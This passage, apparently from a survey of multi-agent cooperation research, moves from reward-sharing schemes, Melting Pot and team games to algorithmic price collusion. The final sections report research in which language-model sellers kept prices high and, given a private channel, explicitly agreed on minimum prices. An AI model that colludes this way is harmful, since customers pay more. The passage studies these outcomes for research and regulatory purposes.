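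In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under a token scheme called MATE, cooperation is worthwhile in this game if the token is worth at least 1 point. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma the same, but a token worth 1 is then far too small. A change in prices or a worn sensor could have a similar effect.

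Altmann and colleagues' alternative, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards themselves:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

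Suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, sends back −3. The defector's adjusted reward is 0 − 3 = −3, and the cooperator's is −3 + 3 = 0. The two have swapped payoffs, so cooperating is now better by 2 points whatever the other player does. Scaling all the payoffs scales the differences equally, so cooperation remains the better choice.

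In a version of Harvest with 12 agents, MATE did slightly better than DRIVE when the size of the rewards was fixed. When the size changed during training, MATE kept its level of cooperation in only one case, a steady increase in Harvest. DRIVE was largely unaffected by three of the four patterns of change tested. Under the fourth, an oscillation that sometimes brought rewards close to zero, it lost cooperation briefly and then recovered. The proof that cooperation becomes the better choice covers only two players, and it doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

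DRIVE depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sending false differences could impose undeserved penalties and undermine cooperation. An agent could also cheat more simply by ignoring the exchange, which changes only the rewards that agents learn from. A defector still keeps the apples it takes, so a principal who cares about the apples could gain, at least for a while, by sending such an agent.

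Inequity aversion and DRIVE both subtract one agent's reward from another's, which assumes that the two rewards are in the same units. Rewards counted in apples are easy to compare. Two companies might compare profits, but two governments have no obvious common unit for their gains from a fishing treaty, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

### Learning the incentive

In the remedies so far, a person decides what to reward agents for. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, instead had a program infer a reward from examples of groups that did well or badly. They used a small version of Harvest with two agents and one tree.

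The researchers recorded 500 games in which two agents moved at random, and removed some of the apples halfway through each game. They scored how well each pair withstood this shock, based on the pair's consumption, the apples left, the inequality between the agents and the time each went without food. A program then searched for a reward function that gave higher totals to games with better scores. New agents learned from this shared reward combined with their own consumption.

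In tests with several kinds of shock, the pair ate the last apple, ending all regrowth, in 13.2% of games. Ordinary learners ate the last apple much more often, and also ate less over the whole game. Combining the shared reward with individual consumption was important, because some agents trained on the shared reward alone preserved the apples by hardly eating.

On a larger map with four agents and three trees, agents using the method ate the last apple in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary learners, and averaged 22.9 apples instead of 16.7. They also scored higher for withstanding shocks, but that difference was not statistically significant.

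Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues still did much of the design work themselves. They devised the six features used in the best reward function, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple, and chose that function after comparing 27 configurations. The scoring also requires a full view of the map and knowledge of when the shock began. The researchers trained all the agents in a group on the same kind of reward, so the results don't show how these agents would fare alongside a selfish harvester.

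### Melting Pot: meeting strangers in a group

*Melting Pot*, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, extends cross-play to groups and to games with mixed motives. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, including some where players have different roles.

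Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. In the test, some of those agents play with bots they have never met, such as one in Cleanup that cleans only if others are cleaning. The test shows whether the trained agents can adapt to the bots' behavior when in the minority, and whether they still cooperate with each other when in the majority with a few bots present. The score is the average reward of only the trained agents.

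Another test fills every player's place with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. It exposes groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. In one game about keeping two chemical cycles running, a group that did well in training and in most other tests did badly in this one, because some of its members had specialised and needed others to do the remaining tasks.

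The 2021 experiments compared three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a *prosocial* version that gave every agent the group's average reward. The scoring scale ran from the worst agent, usually one that acted at random, to the best, usually one trained directly on the test scenario.

High training reward did not reliably predict good results with unfamiliar agents. In group versions of the stag hunt and a game in which players must agree on one of two unequally attractive options, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their ordinary versions. With unfamiliar bots, the prosocial versions scored much closer to random play. They had met only cooperators in training, and defectors exploited them.

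Prosocial agents scored lower than ordinary ones in every game except Cleanup, where only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. An agent that never cleans gets nothing from a dirty river, but one that always cooperates can be exploited in other games. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would have to adjust its selfishness to the situation.

In Cleanup and the open version of Harvest, agents trained directly on a test scenario, with its bots, to maximise their own reward sometimes scored below agents that had never seen it. Several of these self-interested agents had to share the same river or trees, and they failed to cooperate with one another.

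The choice of score also matters. The bots usually earned more when the visitors were prosocial, but the main score leaves out this benefit. This became an issue in a public contest in 2023. The organisers' page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the contest ranked entries by what the submitted agents earned. On the contest's scale, described in *Beyond the high score* (2025), 1 matches the best of the organisers' own agents and 0 the worst.

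An entry could therefore score above 1 by helping unfamiliar agents or by exploiting them, so ranking entries by their own reward alone is a poor guide to which agents people would want to share a fishery with. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of the top 12 teams' agents with those of the bots around them, and finds support for using further measures.

### Language models with a fishery

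Language models start with some knowledge of overfishing, so they need less trial and error than the agents in Harvest. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether this helps. Five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river that they can pollute. Each month, every agent decides how much to use, and then the group talks.

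The fish left in the lake double each month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Starting from 100 tonnes, the group can therefore catch 50 tonnes, or 10 per agent, without reducing the next month's stock. If each agent takes 15 tonnes, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, so the group can't repeat its 75-tonne catch the next month.

Most of the 15 models caused the resource to collapse within the simulated year, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, as did a prompt telling them what would happen if everybody took more than a certain amount. Melting Pot's test with identical copies examines much the same question of what happens when everyone behaves alike, except that here the agents could consider it before they acted.

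These models are now old, and their failures shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did far better when a dilemma was repeated, as it is in a year of shared fishing. However, defectors in those tests did not use up a stock of fish, so the tests don't show how well the same models would manage one.

### Planners tested on people

The studies described so far in this section involved only programs. Two experiments used reinforcement learning to train a *planner*, a program that sets some of the conditions under which a group interacts, and then tested it on people. Such direct tests of transfer to the real world are rare.

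In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) studied networks of 16 people playing for real money. In each round, a player could pay to benefit all their neighbours in the network. A planner trained in simulation recommended which links between players to make or break.

By the end of the game, 77.7% of choices were cooperative in groups with the planner, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed. The groups with the planner included 208 people in 13 sessions, and the fixed groups included 176 people in 11. People in the same session influence one another, so the comparison is effectively between 13 groups and 11, but the difference is large.

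Earlier approaches had separated defectors from cooperators, but the planner also learned an unexpected strategy of placing defectors in small neighbourhoods of very cooperative people, where they tended to start cooperating. Son and colleagues had found that programs cooperate more when they can choose their own partners. Here, a third party's choice of partners had a similar effect on people.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a shared fund in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. In every round, a planner divides money from the fund among the players. Each player can keep the money or return some of it, and returned money grows. If people return too little, the fund runs out.

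The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, much as Carroll and colleagues had done for Overcooked. They then trained the planner on these imitations to maximise the players' total earnings, and tested it with new human groups. It produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the simpler rules they compared it with. The planner was more generous when the fund was full, and it temporarily gave less to people who had kept too much. Unlike the fines in Harvest, this penalty destroys nothing, because the withheld money stays in the fund.

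After studying the planner's behavior, the researchers wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the original. Popularity would matter outside the laboratory, where members of a group can often refuse a planner or vote it out. In both experiments, the researchers gave the planner its role before play began. A fishing cooperative might agree to appoint a planner, but states that share a sea would first have to agree on who controls the planner, which is another problem of cooperation.

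## Team games: cooperation within groups that compete

Rivalry between groups might encourage cooperation without a planner, since people often set aside their quarrels when they face a common opponent. A rival could make teammates more skilful at working together, or it could make selfish members willing to make sacrifices for their group. The two best-known team-game systems are evidence only about skill, because their designers rewarded teammates for winning together.

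### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it home. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to base, and a tagged carrier drops the flag. A capture counts only while the team's own flag is safe at its base, so a team has to both attack and defend. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

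Each agent saw only its own screen and the game's points, and could not send messages to its teammate. Training repeated three steps:

1. The system picked one of 30 agents and three others of similar skill, and split them at random into two teams of two.
2. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, which gave a weight to each of 13 events, such as capturing the flag, being tagged or having a teammate capture the flag.
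3. From time to time, the system estimated whether two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. A clearly weaker agent was overwritten with the stronger one's network and reward weights, which then sometimes changed slightly at random.

Matching agents by skill kept the games close and made them harder as the population improved. The third step favoured reward weights that helped a team win, even if they earned the individual fewer points. By comparison, an agent that practised against itself and was rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because the reward came too rarely.

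The agents' teamwork changed as their opponents improved. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end. The internal reward for tagging opponents and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled.

Jaderberg and colleagues then had 40 experienced players join randomly mixed teams of people and agents, without telling them which players were agents. Pairs of people averaged 16 fewer captures per game than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won about 5% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. But a strong player can also win games for a weak partner without coordinating, and the agents were much more accurate than people, hitting their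 target in 80% of tagging attempts compared with 48%.

Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, won only 25% of their games against a pair of agents on changing maps. On a single fixed map, the testers learned the routes the agents usually took and were winning consistently after six hours.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a longer and more complicated video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled a team with five copies of one neural network.

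Winning earned a reward, as did smaller achievements such as collecting gold. The system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, which made the rewards zero-sum between the teams. It then blended each hero's reward with the average for its team:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 called *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2.

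Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to pursue the team's success, but they started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 later. In small tests of early training, agents with no team spirit (τ at 0) improved fastest at first, and those with τ at 0.5 did best later. Heroes learn basic skills sooner when less of their reward depends on their teammates. The researchers expected full sharing (τ at 1) to work best at the end of training but did not test this.

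OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older versions, favoring those that were still hard to beat. The older opponents kept it from forgetting how to handle earlier strategies. After ten months, it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against teams from the public, though 3,140 of those wins were games that people had abandoned.

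These results came from copies of one network playing together. Like the Hanabi agents' scores with their training partners, they don't show how well the program would work with human teammates.

### Why a rival might help

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a 19-by-19 board to explain how other players can make a task richer. A lone player who has to surround as much territory as possible can place stones all along the edge, and then has nothing more to learn. With an opponent, the same board can support a game as deep as Go, because each good strategy gives the other side a new problem to solve.

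They call such a sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum* and suggest that under some conditions the challenges keep getting more complex. This is a hypothesis about how agents acquire new abilities, which need not be cooperative. A rival team might create a need for better passing and defence, or just for better aim.

Selection between groups might also explain why members make sacrifices for one another. Suppose each member of a four-person team can give up 1 point to give each of the three teammates 1 point. If everyone helps, each person gets 3 − 1 = 2 points and the team gets 8. If one person holds back, that person gets 3, the others get 1 each, and the team's total falls to 6. Selection within the team therefore favours holding back, while selection between teams favours helping.

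Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, combined reinforcement learning with simulated natural selection at more than one level. Their agents acquired a tendency to cooperate in two environments where individual and group interests conflicted sharply. This supports the idea that selection can produce willingness to cooperate as well as skill at it. However, selection between groups requires only that more successful groups leave more successors, so the groups need not meet or harm one another.

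*Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020) describes another explanation, the *interdependence hypothesis*, in which human cooperation began in situations like the stag hunt. The paper contrasts this with explanations based on altruism. If people could get more food by hunting together, they had a reason to cooperate even without an enemy. The agents in Wolfpack learned to hunt together for much the same reason, without a rival pack.

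### Training with and without rivals

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested their Capture the Flag agents in *fetch*, a version of the game without opponents, and compared them with agents trained only on fetch. The table gives the average number of flags that two copies of the same agent brought home per match. The simpler agent lacked a part of the network that tracked events over longer periods.

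| Agent | Trained against rivals | Trained without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 37 | 44 |
| Simpler version | 23 | 30 |

When tested on fetch, which has no rivals, the full agents trained against rivals scored 84% as many flags as those trained on fetch, so they kept much of their teamwork without a rival. But training on fetch worked better for both versions, so the agents did not need competition to learn this kind of coordination. The comparison favours the fetch-trained agents, since they had practised the exact task. It also does not measure willingness to cooperate, because both players in fetch want the same thing.

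Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing willingness. They took their idea from a theory about people, according to which repeated dealings and competition between groups produce strong cooperation only when combined. In their experiment, six copies of a language model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three sets of rules:

- With repetition only, everyone played everyone else, and each player's goal was the highest personal score.
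- With group competition only, two teams of three played each other, and the goal was the highest group score.
- In the combined version, everyone played both teammates and rivals, and the goal was the highest group and personal score.

The researchers called the two choices "action a" and "action b" so that the models would not simply respond to the words "cooperate" and "defect". The table shows how often each model cooperated across five tournaments of each kind.

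| Model | Repetition only | Group competition only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version, and mainly with teammates. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they didn't know whether they were facing a teammate or a rival. Cogito, the third model, cooperated most under group competition alone. Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour.

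The instructions could explain the increase even if rivalry had no effect. In the game described to the models, two cooperating teammates earn 6 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2. A player trying to raise the group's score should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, whether or not another team exists. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the researchers would have needed a group with the same shared goal and no opponent. They also prompted small models without training them, so the experiment shows how these models respond to a description of rivalry but not what agents would learn from actually competing.

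Neither experiment tests whether rival teams can learn to cooperate with each other. The Capture the Flag agents changed teammates from game to game, which might make it easier for them to accept a former opponent as a partner. But their training never rewarded the two teams for achieving something together, and OpenAI Five's zero-sum reward made such a shared reward impossible.

### Cooperation that leaves everyone worse off

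Cooperation within a team can also be harmful once outsiders are counted. Suppose the action from the earlier example also lowers the payoff of each of the other team's four members by 1, for a total loss of 4. The person who takes the action still loses 1, and their teammates still gain 3 in total.

| Who is counted | Effect of one action |
|---|---|
| The person who acts | −1 |
| That person's team | −1 + 3 = 2 |
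| Both teams | −1 + 3 − 4 = −2 |

Selfish members would not take this action, so everyone would get 0. If all eight people act, each team gains 4 × 2 = 8 from its own members' actions and loses 4 × 4 = 16 from the other team's, for a total of −8. Cooperation within the teams therefore leaves every person worse off by 2 than if everyone had been selfish.

If the members of each team choose together, the payoffs for the two teams are:

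| | Other team acts | Other team refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Team acts** | −8, −8 | 8, −16 |
| **Team refrains** | −16, 8 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the teams. Acting is cooperation towards teammates, but it is defection towards the other team.

OpenAI Five's method of sharing rewards would produce this result. If the opponents' rewards are not subtracted, acting changes a member's own reward by −1 and the team's average by 2/4 = 0.5. The blended reward then changes by −(1 − τ) + 0.5τ = 1.5τ − 1, which is positive when team spirit (τ) is above 2/3. Subtracting the opponents' rewards counts harm to the other team as a gain, so any team spirit above 0 makes acting worthwhile. The subtraction suits Dota 2, where a team can win only if the other loses, but not a situation in which both teams could avoid a loss.

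If the blended reward instead used the average of all eight people, acting would lower that average by 2/8 = 0.25, and nobody would gain by acting at any value of τ. Agents with high team spirit can thus still do harm if the average leaves out the people they affect.

The result also depends on the size of the harm. If each action harmed the other team by 1 instead of 4, it would produce an overall gain of 1, and cooperation within the teams would benefit the two teams combined. When its rival refrains, a team gets the same score in both cases, so we cannot tell from that score whether its cooperation is good for the two teams combined.

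### Do larger groups win in the end?

Dafoe and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that biologists see the history of life as the formation of ever larger cooperative structures, from groups of genes to many-celled bodies and complex societies. Human communities have grown too, and people have learned to handle problems ranging from personal disputes to arms control. If larger and more inclusive groups tend to prevail, harmful cooperation within small groups may be a passing stage.

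The two-team example gives this argument some support. When both teams act, each gets −8. If they merged and considered the welfare of all eight members, nobody would act and each former team would get 0, so both would gain. But if only one team can act, it already gets 8 and would lose all of that by merging on equal terms. Conflict can give evenly matched groups a reason to merge, while a dominant group may prefer to keep exploiting its neighbour or to absorb it by force.

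The historical record is also hard to interpret. The large structures that exist today are the ones that survived, so looking only at them makes growth seem more reliable than it was. Empires have often broken up, which is partly why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. These break-ups can count as evidence against a trend towards ever larger structures, but nearly all the resulting states joined a worldwide organisation, which can count as evidence for one. To test for such a trend fairly, researchers would have to define a cooperative structure in advance and count failures and break-ups along with successes. They would also have to record what happened to outsiders, since a group can win by harming them.

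Dafoe and colleagues themselves warn that people can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are closely related to the ability to coerce. The hopeful view also conflicts with the idea that groups need a rival to cooperate. A group that included everyone would have no rival, so the worldwide cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic would have to depend on something else.

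## Pricing algorithms: cooperation that harms customers

When two petrol stations on the same street cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Competition law therefore forbids firms from agreeing not to compete on price. But firms increasingly let software set their prices, and some of that software learns from experience. Learning programs can come to reciprocate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they might also learn to keep prices high without anyone instructing them to.

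### Competing on price

In *Bertrand competition*, each firm sets a price and customers decide where to buy. If the products are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller, so the firms undercut each other until the price is close to cost. If the products differ a little, a firm can charge somewhat more than cost without losing all its customers.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market of the second kind. Each unit costs the seller 1. With two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first is

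q₁ = exp[4(2 − p₁)] / (exp[4(2 − p₁)] + exp[4(2 − p₂)] + 1)

where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The table applies this formula to 1,000 potential customers.

| Prices | Customers | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 471 each | 223 each |
| Both charge 1.925 | 365 each | 337 each |
| One charges 1.660, the other 1.925 | 624 and 216 | 412 and 200 |

At the competitive price, 1.473, neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. The collusive price, 1.925, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The sellers are in a social dilemma because they together earn the most when both charge 1.925, but each could then earn more by cutting its own price, most profitably to the deviation price of 1.660.

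If they solve it, they gain about 230 between them. Customers lose about 390, measured by the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. Cooperation between the sellers leaves sellers and customers combined about 160 worse off.

If the game is repeated, a seller can play Grim Trigger, responding to any price cut by charging 1.473 forever. A rival that cuts its price gains 75 once and loses 114 in every later period, so cutting is worthwhile only if its discount factor is below about 0.4.

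### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 into this market. Each chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the collusive one. Each observed only the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The sellers had no information about demand and could not communicate. They chose at random at first and gradually explored less. A run ended once neither seller's highest-valued price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

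The researchers measured the result by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is a seller's average profit at the end of training, πᴺ is its profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is its profit at the collusive price. The gain, Δ, is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the main experiment of 1,000 runs, Δ averaged 0.85. With the profits in the table, that is a profit of about 320 for each seller. Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

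Many economists call high prices collusion only if the sellers sustain them by rewarding and punishing each other. Sellers may instead charge too much because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn more. To distinguish the two cases, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies.

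For example, the other seller responded by cutting its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The sellers also priced almost competitively when they had no memory, which made punishment impossible, and when they gave future profits too little weight for punishment to matter. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to collude.

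### Slow and identical learners

In one typical setting, the sellers needed 850,000 periods of training to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their software in a simulation before using it.

However, a simulation might not prepare a seller for the rival it will meet. When the researchers paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Like the Hanabi agents in cross-play, the sellers had learned conventions that worked only with their training partners, although here the failure protected customers. This protection was temporary, because the sellers kept learning and settled into stable strategies again in less than a tenth of the original time, at a somewhat lower profit than with their original partners.

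The sellers also used the same algorithm, which may have made coordination easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all research on learning sellers gives them the same algorithm, and that most of it covers only two firms. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.71 even when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, but those sellers still learned in the same way. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes an experiment in which a faster learner based on a neural network exploited a Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

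There is also no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). So the experiment is better evidence that learning software can produce high prices than that shops' pricing software actually does.

### Punishment or a failure to explore?

A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so it may never correct an early mistake about a low price. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' Q-learners sometimes kept giving in a donation game played once. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes algorithms that also estimate what other prices would have earned. These algorithms priced competitively, while those that learned only from the prices they charged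 could keep prices close to the monopoly level.

The forced price cut was supposed to rule this out. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found the same fall and recovery. They then stopped the sellers from learning and tried other tests:

- They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 pairs, the rival still responded by lowering its price, and both prices then usually recovered as before.
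- They started each pair from all 225 possible situations. In 914 pairs, every start led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices, so a recovery after a price cut was no sign of a special response to cheating.
- They paired each seller with a scripted partner that played Grim Trigger, starting from a high price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's actual partner. A single cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. The best plan, which could change prices repeatedly and anticipate the partner's reactions, earned 17.5% more on average than continuing to collude.

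The last result weakens the original interpretation most, because a punishment that deters only one clumsy kind of cheating can't explain why prices stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that sellers fail to cheat because they stopped exploring before they discovered how to do it profitably.

Some of the evidence still favours Calvano and colleagues. They had also noticed that nearly all their pairs returned to the same prices from any starting point, and took this to mean that cooperation was robust. They point out that after a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, which has no obvious explanation if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point. In about half of their runs, both sellers were playing a best response to each other along their usual path, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. Lopes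 de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to Calvano and colleagues having checked single price changes instead of whole plans.

Differences in training may also explain part of the gap. Most pairs in the later study trained for a fixed two million steps, with regular restarts. In five pairs trained by the original stopping rule, the best plan gained only 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much of the gap longer training would close.

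Customers pay the high price whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what a regulator could do. If prices are high because a price cut would trigger retaliation, a regulator could look for software that retaliates. There may be no retaliation to find if prices are high because sellers stopped exploring.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on stations' margins. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article with the same main title, explain the method:

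1. Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four habits: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.
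2. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology, and its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station.
3. They compared the effect in places with different numbers of competing stations.

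Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at fuel stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

This pattern is informative because software that merely predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles punishment, though an ordinary promise to match any lower price would produce the same responses.

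Fast software could also raise prices without learning to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model firms whose software reacts to rivals' prices. A rival gains little by undercutting such a firm, because the firm matches the cut before many customers have switched. In the model, prices can rise for everyone even if only one firm has the faster software. The German study found no such increase when only some local stations adopted the software. But the model also allows collusive prices when every firm has fast software, so it could explain the rise in markets where every station adopted it.

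Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but Clark and Ershov note that the data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier's design could have reduced competition without the programs learning anything about each other. The study is therefore good evidence that adoption reduced competition, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude as Calvano's did.

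People can also interfere with the software. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but they often overrode it or undercut the prices that other people's algorithms set. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm made collusion more likely. This protection against collusion may be weaker in practice, because Clark and Ershov report that, according to the developers of the commercial software, most firms using it let it run without human intervention.

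### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow training does not apply to language models, because they start with some knowledge of business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026) put pairs of GPT-4 sellers into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted only 300 periods. Each seller received up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program.

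The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the seller to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first repeated that the seller should avoid anything that reduced profit. The second added that a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but the first set led to much higher prices and brought the two sellers' combined profit close to its maximum.

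A small change in wording therefore had a large effect on customers. A firm could write the first version in good faith, and a regulator reading it would find nothing improper.

Fish and colleagues also examined why the sellers kept prices up. The sellers' written plans sometimes warned against starting a price war, although only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes. Prices then rose substantially higher than without the change. This is better evidence of a reason for high prices than the forced cut alone, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and observed the effect. It doesn't show how much of the original price increase came from this concern, since the sellers rarely wrote about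 it.

The high prices also appeared when the two firms used different algorithms, and when the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a game where firms choose how much of each of several products to sell, and found that the language models cooperated in another way, by dividing the market between them.

Most of this work involves two sellers, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate which products each would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly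 agreed on minimum prices.

Without any direct communication, the agents used the public list of prices to match one another exactly. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under full competition, so the important question is how far the price stayed above the wholesale cost. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence. (Language models running a simulated vending business have formed cartels as well.)

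Anthropic attributes such behaviour partly to the agents' similarity, since copies of a model tend to respond to a situation in the same way. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. A market run by similar agents might therefore have long periods of high prices and sudden price wars, instead of the more varied behaviour of different human managers.

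### Agreements and parallel prices

Competition law generally treats the two versions of Anthropic's experiment differently. Competing firms that agree on a minimum price break the law, even if customers hardly notice the effect. If each firm instead watches its rivals and independently decides to match their prices, it usually does not break the law, however much customers pay. Lawyers call this *tacit* or *parallel* behaviour.

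Courts draw the line here partly because high prices are hard to interpret. Two gas stations may raise prices together because they colluded or because oil became more expensive. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities have therefore looked for communication between competitors. Authorities can't inspect the rule a manager uses to respond to a rival, but a message or a meeting can leave evidence.

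Learning software fits badly into this scheme. The sellers in Calvano's experiment never communicated, and nobody instructed them to collude. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopted such software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. *Learning to Charge More* likewise says that high prices are generally lawful when autonomous algorithms set them without ever communicating. It adds that the American cases on pricing algorithms up to 2025 still depended on showing an agreement.

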